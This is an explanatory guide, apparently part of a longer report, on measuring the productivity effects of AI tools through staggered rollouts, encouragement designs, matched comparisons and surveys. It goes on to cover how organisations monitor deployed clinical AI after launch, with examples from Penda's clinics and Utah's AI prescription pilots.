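An organisation that can't withhold a tool from anyone for long can still introduce it to different people at different times. Evaluators then compare the change in output among people who have just started using it with the change among colleagues who don't have it yet, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If new users' output rises by 40% while their colleagues' rises by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.40/1.10, or a gain of 27%.

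This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool (the "parallel trends" assumption). If managers choose the order at random, that should be true on average. People waiting for the tool may still use a private account, or put off suitable work until the tool arrives. Putting off work would make their output look too low before the launch and too high after it.

In most companies, people start using AI when they like. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the project. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

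The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. How much of that increase came from AI depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI | 42% |
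| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 22% |
| New users against only those who hadn't yet started (two methods) | 14% and 18% |
| Main estimate, at the amount of AI use reached by April 2026 | 46% |

The fourth row compares new users only with people who haven't started using the tool. This avoids a well-known error that can occur when early users serve as the comparison group. Suppose a tool raises each user's output by another 10 units every quarter. In the same quarter, an early user goes from 110 to 120 and a new user goes from 100 to 110. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of zero, although the tool is helping both of them. Neither estimate in the fourth row was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

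The main estimate is higher because it includes gains that grow as people use AI more. About 70% of the estimate comes from this growth. The link between AI use and gains is an association, and the causation may partly run the other way, since productive developers write more code overall and therefore more code with AI. He and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the direction of the trend than on its size.

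They place AI's total effect on the company somewhere between 46% and 109%. The range is wide because much of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. Better models could have caused it, but so could anything else that changed in those months. By then, so many of the company's developers had started using AI that few were left to compare with, and only 36 worked without it after the release of Opus 4.6. METR also lost its comparison group, but because developers refused to take part.

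A company needs to plan a staggered rollout before the tool becomes popular. If it waits until most staff have started using the tool, it can still collect plenty of data, but it will have lost the comparison group that could show what would have happened without the tool.

### Random encouragement

Evaluators can also leave everyone free to use the tool and randomise only who is encouraged to use it. Half the staff, chosen by chance, might get an invitation, a short demonstration or help with installation. Nobody loses access, so this is much easier to arrange than a ban.

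METR's 2025 trial partly resembled this design, because developers in the AI condition were allowed but not required to use AI. Becker and colleagues found that they didn't use it in about 16% of the tasks with labelled screen recordings. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of allowing AI. If allowing AI affected only the tasks where developers used it, the slowdown on those tasks would be about 19%/0.84, or 23%.

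The same division gives the effect of the tool in an encouragement study:

effect of use = difference in results between the groups / difference in the share who use the tool

Suppose 70% of the encouraged staff use a tool and 40% of the others do. The encouraged staff complete an average of 10.6 cases a week and the others complete 10.0. Encouragement raised average output by 0.6 cases a week but changed the behaviour of only 30% of people, so the estimated effect on those people is 0.6/0.3, or two extra cases a week.

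The calculation assumes that encouragement affects results only by getting people to use the tool. A demonstration that also teaches better record-keeping would break that assumption, and the effect of the better record-keeping would be wrongly attributed to the tool. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't make anyone less likely to use the tool.

Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people whom an invitation can persuade to use the tool. It excludes enthusiasts who would use it anyway, the group missing from METR's follow-up.

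The method also needs many participants. If encouragement raises use by 30 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 11 times (1/0.3²) as many people as in a trial where everyone follows their assignment. If it raises use only from 90% to 95%, the factor is 400. This rules out the design for most programming teams today. It would have suited the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians initially used rarely. Penda could have offered coaching to a random half of them.

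### Before and after, with a similar group

When a tool is already in use and nobody assigned it at random, evaluators can compare its users with similar people who didn't have it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this with more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who started using an AI coding tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They compared how each person's output changed from their own average over the preceding 11 weeks.

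Comparing this year's adopters with developers from a year earlier avoids two problems with using today's non-users. Some developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Those who really don't use it may be less committed to their work, which would make the tool look better than it is. But the comparison adds an assumption that, without the tool, this year's adopters would have followed the same path as last year's developers.

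The timing of adoption can also mislead, because people often try a new tool when they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription that had no AI features. In the first week after people subscribed, their commits rose by 137% relative to the comparison group. The rise soon faded, and they found no long-run effect. A company that compared the week before a launch with the week after could therefore see measured output more than double even if the tool had no effect.

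For this reason, their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30. By then, the estimated gain was 23% for Docker, a non-AI tool that may itself make developers more productive, and 109% for coding agents that work alongside the developer. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy people adopting tools, most of the gain from agents would remain.

A comparison with randomised experiments is also fairly reassuring. For autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool in the study, the estimated gain in commits was 36%, compared with about 26% in earlier field experiments. No such experiment was available for the newer agents, so their larger estimated gains depend more on the matching.

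The headline gain of 180% is the sum of the estimates for three kinds of tool: 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside a developer and 34% for agents that work alone. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers never observed a group of developers whose output rose by 180%.

The study's estimate is also an average of each developer's percentage gain, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter. The 62% figure is more relevant to an employer of full-time programmers.

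### Asking people how much they gain

A survey needs no comparison group because respondents imagine how they would have worked without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

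AI can increase speed and value by different amounts because it changes what people choose to do. Suppose someone spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work and 10 hours using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is 3 times as fast. But without AI she would not have built most of the dashboards. If everything she built with AI is worth only as much as 20 hours of her usual work, her week produced the value of 50 usual hours instead of 40, which is 1.25 times as much.

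The survey answers depend on people knowing how their month would have gone without AI, and METR's own trial gives good reason to doubt that they do. Developers in the trial believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. There is no reason to expect people to misjudge today's agents by the same factor as the chat tools of early 2025, so dividing the survey's figure of 3 by 1.5 to get 2 would not be a reliable correction.

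Survey respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. These were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR found more direct signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

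METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. The sample also has a selection effect, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Surveys are still useful for finding out where people think a tool helps and how they have rearranged their work. To estimate the size of the gain, METR recommends asking about value and including managers, who may be less biased about their employees' gains. Observing people's behaviour may also help. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but the question was hypothetical. METR suggests actually taking away some people's access next time, which would make their answers more serious but bring back the problem of people refusing.

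Logs don't rely on people's memory. METR has used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, to look for an upper bound on the gain. But a transcript can't show whether someone would have done the task at all without AI.

### How the measure changes the answer

Even with a perfect comparison group, an evaluator still has to choose what to measure. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they also took 19% longer to finish. An employer who counted only lines could have concluded that AI made them more productive. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance so that longer code or smaller tasks wouldn't be mistaken for higher productivity.

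The company that doubled its pull requests had made the number of pull requests an official target, so developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. found little sign of this, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

But the count used as the target didn't measure how the extra code affected reviewers. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though this measure wouldn't detect code that works now but is hard to maintain.

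Demirer and colleagues followed the gains through successive stages of software production. The table adds their estimates for the three kinds of tool, as they do for the 180%:

| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

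Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, so these steps hold back the gains from writing it faster. In their model, if one stage produces *A* times as much as before and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, from 0 to 1, and *σ* is how easily more material can replace human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, ten times as much code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. Unlimited code would raise it by about the same amount, because the reviewers would have no more time than before.

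The model fits the pattern but doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers chose *σ* to match these same estimates. Part of the drop could come from AI writing longer code for the same result, which would inflate the first row most. The figure for releases covers a minority of developers, because the method requires at least one release in the weeks before adoption. The gains also varied by tool. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex.

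The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

Companies usually care more about use and sales than about commits, but prices, advertising and competitors also affect use and sales. A measure that the tool affects a little more directly may be more practical, as with treatment failure at Penda. For example, a company could count finished features that have passed a proper review, and track reviewers' workload alongside them.

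## Keeping watch after launch

Penda's rollout study tested AI Consult with GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda can easily substitute another model because the tool relies on instructions to a general model rather than a specially trained one. But each substitution produces a system that the study didn't test.

### Why results expire

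Drift is a change over time in the model, its inputs or the surrounding work that makes earlier evaluation results unreliable. The model's supplier may cause drift without telling anyone. If a clinic's software requests a model by a general name, the supplier can redirect that name to a newer version. Requesting a specific dated version prevents this until the supplier withdraws that version.

The organisation can also cause drift by editing its own prompt. Penda sets which problems trigger a red alert mainly through the prompt's wording and examples, so changing a few sentences could add or remove hundreds of alerts a day.

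The cases change even if nobody touches the software. El Arab and colleagues name three forms of this problem in medical AI. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when the rainy season brings more patients with fever. Concept drift means that the right answer to the same input has changed, as when a health ministry recommends a different antibiotic. Calibration decay means that a tool's predicted probabilities have become less accurate, as when 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% used to fall ill, and now 30% do.

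Staff habits change too, as people find shortcuts, stop reading alerts that are usually wrong, or leave and are replaced by colleagues who missed the training.

### Which changes need a fresh evaluation

A new trial after every update would be impossible, since suppliers release models faster than a trial the size of Penda's can finish. The right check depends on what changed:

| Change | Fresh evaluation |
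|---|---|
| New model version | Replay recent cases, grade the answers that differ, then run the new version silently for a few days |
| New instructions, alert thresholds or reference documents | Replay recent cases, count the alerts and grade those that appeared or disappeared |
| New guideline | Write test cases for the new rule and run them before it takes effect |
| New site or type of patient | Run the tool silently there and grade a separate sample |
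| End of coaching, high staff turnover or a heavier workload | Observe use again and compare how often people follow good and bad advice |
| More authority, such as issuing prescriptions instead of suggesting them | Start again from priorities and permission, and run a new comparison |

Replay takes little of experts' time because they need to grade only the answers that changed. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 recent cases through the old and new versions, and the answers differ in substance in 120. Experts grade those 120 pairs without knowing which version wrote which answer. They find that only the new version is right in 70 cases, only the old version is right in 30, and the two are equally good in 20. The new version makes about 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, with a margin of error of about 20 either way. The experts should still check whether the 30 cases that got worse have something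 in common, such as all involving newborns.

Running the old version twice also helps. If its answers differ between runs in 90 of the 1,000 cases, most of the 120 differences have little to do with the update.

Replay can't show how people will react to the new version. If that version raises twice as many alerts, or words them much more confidently, the clinic should observe its use again, even if the advice is better.

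### A monitoring plan

Some problems arise without any change that would prompt a fresh evaluation, so the organisation also needs routine monitoring. A plan for a tool like AI Consult could have five parts:

1. Experts grade a random sample of outputs every week.
2. Software checks every output for problems that a computer can count.
3. Staff and patients have an easy way to report incidents, and someone replies to them.
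4. The team writes down in advance which results will trigger which action.
5. A named person can switch the tool off.

The automatic checks can cover missing answers, delays, the share of each alert colour and how often people follow the advice. Penda's tool makes more than 8,000 model calls a day. If 10% of them normally produce a red alert, a rise to 11% would stand out within a day or so. Graders would then know to review the red alerts, since the count alone can't show whether the extra ones are mistakes.

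Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to count, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. During Penda's rollout, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, or about 3 for every 10,000 visits, although the physician panel found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits it graded. Staff will probably report more if the form takes a minute, they don't risk punishment, and they later hear what changed as a result.

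In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah of an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a language model reviews every patient interaction, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician. The company has to tell users how to complain to the state, and every month it reports complaints and any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time. But the agreement's list of benchmarks gives no target values, so people could disagree about whether a bad month's results justify action.

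The pilot also shows why people need to know who can stop a tool. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. The board only advises, while the state's AI office can change or cancel the pilot.

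In a clinic network that is open around the clock, the person with the authority to switch the tool off needs a deputy at night, and neither should have to ask the supplier first. Often the safest way to switch a tool off is to hide its outputs but keep it running. This protects patients from its mistakes, and the team can still collect the data it needs to find out what went wrong.

### What a weekly sample can detect

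A common way to set an alarm limit is to take the normal error rate *p* and add three standard errors, which depend on the number of outputs graded, *n*:

limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a normal error rate of 5% and 200 graded outputs a week, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points and the limit is 9.6%. Graders would therefore raise the alarm at 20 or more errors in a week. If the true rate stays at 5%, this happens by chance about once in seven years.

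Keeping false alarms this rare means the check also misses real problems. If the error rate doubles to 10%, graders will find 20 errors in an average week, so the alarm has only a 53% chance of going off that week. The chance of at least one alarm is 78% after two weeks and 95% after four. In a service producing 7,000 outputs a week, each week of delay means about 350 extra errors.

The team can grade more outputs or pool several weeks:

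| Outputs in the check | Alarm limit | Chance of catching a rise to 10% | Chance of catching a rise to 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one week) | 9.6% | 53% | 12% |
| 400 (two weeks, or a double sample) | 8.3% | 86% | 25% |
| 800 (four weeks, or a fourfold sample) | 7.3% | 99% | 57% |

At five minutes per output, grading 200 takes about 17 hours a week and grading 800 takes 67. Pooling requires no extra grading, but it is slower. The figures in the table also hold only if the higher rate lasted for the whole period. One week at 10% after three normal weeks gives an average of about 6.3%, well below the four-week limit. It makes sense to use both a weekly check for sudden failures and a four-week check for gradual decline.

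A lower warning limit also helps. With two standard errors instead of three, the weekly limit is 8.1%, which catches a doubling 79% of the time but raises a false warning about once every ten months. With false warnings that frequent, a warning justifies grading another 400 outputs within a few days, but not switching off the tool. As in a silent run, a single case of serious harm should lead to a pause whatever the averages are.

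The limits are reliable only if the estimate of the normal rate is accurate. If the true rate had been 6% all along, the 9.6% limit would produce a false alarm about once a year. A single week's sample can easily be wrong by that much, so the team should base the normal rate on at least a month or two of stable use.

An overall error rate can also hide a very high error rate in a small group. If infants make up 4% of patients and an update makes the tool wrong in half of their cases, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 6.8%. The weekly alarm would go off in about 6% of weeks. Groups at special risk need their own samples, even if the team can review them only monthly.

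### Loosening oversight in stages

Intensive checking is expensive, so organisations usually want to reduce it once a tool has done well. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions does this in three stages of physician review. The system, which belongs to Nolla Health, can choose only from preapproved treatments, offers adults topical medicines and doesn't cover severe acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

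For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 or so, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as promising at least weekly reviews in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

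The table shows what each stage could detect, assuming one prescription per patient and, for the third stage, an invented volume of 500 prescriptions a month:

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest error rate still plausible if reviewers find none | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% | 63% |
| Review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 99% |
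| 10% sample, per month | 50 | 6% | 39% |

The second stage is the most informative, but patients can already have the wrong medicine by the time a physician notices. Each monthly check in the third stage is weaker than the first stage was. Reviewing a fixed percentage of prescriptions also works badly when few people use the service, because 10% of 100 prescriptions is only ten. Reviewing a fixed number each month would be better, at least until the number of prescriptions is large.

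To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With only 100 cases, the agreement test is imprecise. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would still pass about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail 38% of the time.

The target for adverse events is even easier to meet by luck. If 1 patient in 1,000 suffered a serious reaction, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none among the 500 patients in the second stage. The first stage could also end before anyone knows whether the patients got better, because it may last only four weeks and topical acne treatments often take two or three months to work. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, which could supply that evidence later.

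The Doctronic pilot shows that meeting an agreement target can depend on which review is counted. In the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose to 97% after a secondary review. Doctronic would miss a 95% target, like the one for acne, on the first figure but meet it on the second. The rules should specify in advance which review counts and who does it.

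According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best any system could achieve on a first review. Yet the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, to reach agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Those medicines may be easier to agree on. If they aren't, Legion won't be able to meet the targets, or reviewers will feel pressure to agree.

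Patients can also be harmed even when agreement is high. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A physician who reads the system's summary could miss the same warning sign as the system. Utah is therefore sensible to have the disagreements rated by risk as well. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the highest rating so far was "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

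### People who learn from the tool

Some effects take months to appear because they are changes in the people who use the tool. Penda's clinicians, for example, seem to have learned from AI Consult, since the share of visits in which their first drafts triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. A more lenient prompt can't explain the drop, because alerts didn't become rarer in the comparison group, where they were hidden from clinicians.

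This kind of success can make a tool look less useful. A manager who counts corrected alerts would see the number fall, even though 100 fewer visits in every 1,000 now start with a serious problem. To find out whether the habit lasts, Penda could hide the alerts from some experienced users for a few weeks. If the share of their visits that start with a serious problem stayed at 35% instead of returning to 45%, they would no longer need the reminders.

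Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, from October 2026, reports on a three-month randomised trial with patent attorneys. AI improved the quality of work across the board, but its effect on learning depended on experience. After 90 days, senior lawyers who had used AI showed stronger judgement than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain in skill, and more of them scored either high or low.

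The newsletter The Signal gives figures from the paper, which covers 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. When they all worked without AI at the end, those who had used it earlier scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among senior lawyers the difference was 0.45, which would put the average AI user ahead of about two thirds of the non-users.

This is good evidence that AI doesn't always erode skill, particularly since the raters didn't know who had used it, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. But three months is short, and each group of juniors must have been small, so the trial could have missed a moderate gain or loss in their average score. Employers who monitor only averages could also miss a split like the one in the juniors' scores, so they should count how many people fall below an acceptable standard when working without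 the tool.

A trial with law students suggests something similar. One group used AI for a first task, did the next tasks without it and then used it again to revise a memo. The other group had AI only for the revision. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the researchers concluded that AI neither harmed nor promoted independent reasoning. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* is more positive, reporting that students who used AI early did better later even without it.

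When everyone revised their memos with AI, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. AI may have pulled both towards the same middling standard. But some of this would happen without AI, because a memo that scored unusually well partly by luck tends to score lower the next time.

### People who lose skill or stop checking

Other studies have found losses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a test soon afterwards, and those who didn't scored 67%. Like the junior lawyers, these programmers were learning something new, so the result doesn't show that experts forget what they know.

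A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres is more worrying for experts, though it concerns detection software and not generative AI. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found precancerous growths 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. The doctors may have become dependent on it. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones.

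Organisations can test for such losses by having people do a few cases without the tool every few months and having someone else check the results before they take effect. These tests matter most where staff have to take over when the system fails.

Reviewers can become less vigilant even if they remain skilled. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, the share of those requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half. An evaluator can test whether reviewers still notice mistakes by planting some. Staff should know that this happens from time to time, and someone has to remove any planted error that reviewers miss before it can hurt anyone.

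Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors in January and 35 of 50 in June. If 5% of the tool's real drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers miss real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the share of all documents that still have a serious error after review has risen from 0.5% to 1.5%. A weekly sample of the model's drafts would not reveal this increase, because the drafts are no worse than before. Graders also need to see the final documents.

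### How much monitoring organisations do

Published evidence on monitoring is scarce. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of medical AI after its development, and found only 18 that met their criteria. Those 18 include silent trials, safety tests before launch and studies of governance, so even fewer followed a system in live use. The live evidence came mostly from radiology and high-income countries. Other reviews they cite found that organisations' AI frameworks cover planning better than long-term oversight and what to do when something goes wrong.

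These figures don't show how many hospitals monitor their systems, because the review left out regulators' files, suppliers' documents and internal reports, where much of this work would appear. But hospitals can't learn from each other's monitoring if nobody publishes it, and a buyer can't assume that someone else is watching a product. The review also found that monitoring led to action more readily when it was linked to a procedure for correcting problems and to people responsible for it.

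None of the review's five groups of studies is about retiring a system. A tool can easily stay in use just because nobody decides to remove it. Utah's pilots avoid this because each company's exemption from the normal rules ends after 12 months. A clinic could likewise set a date when the tool will be switched off unless someone reviews the evidence and renews its use.
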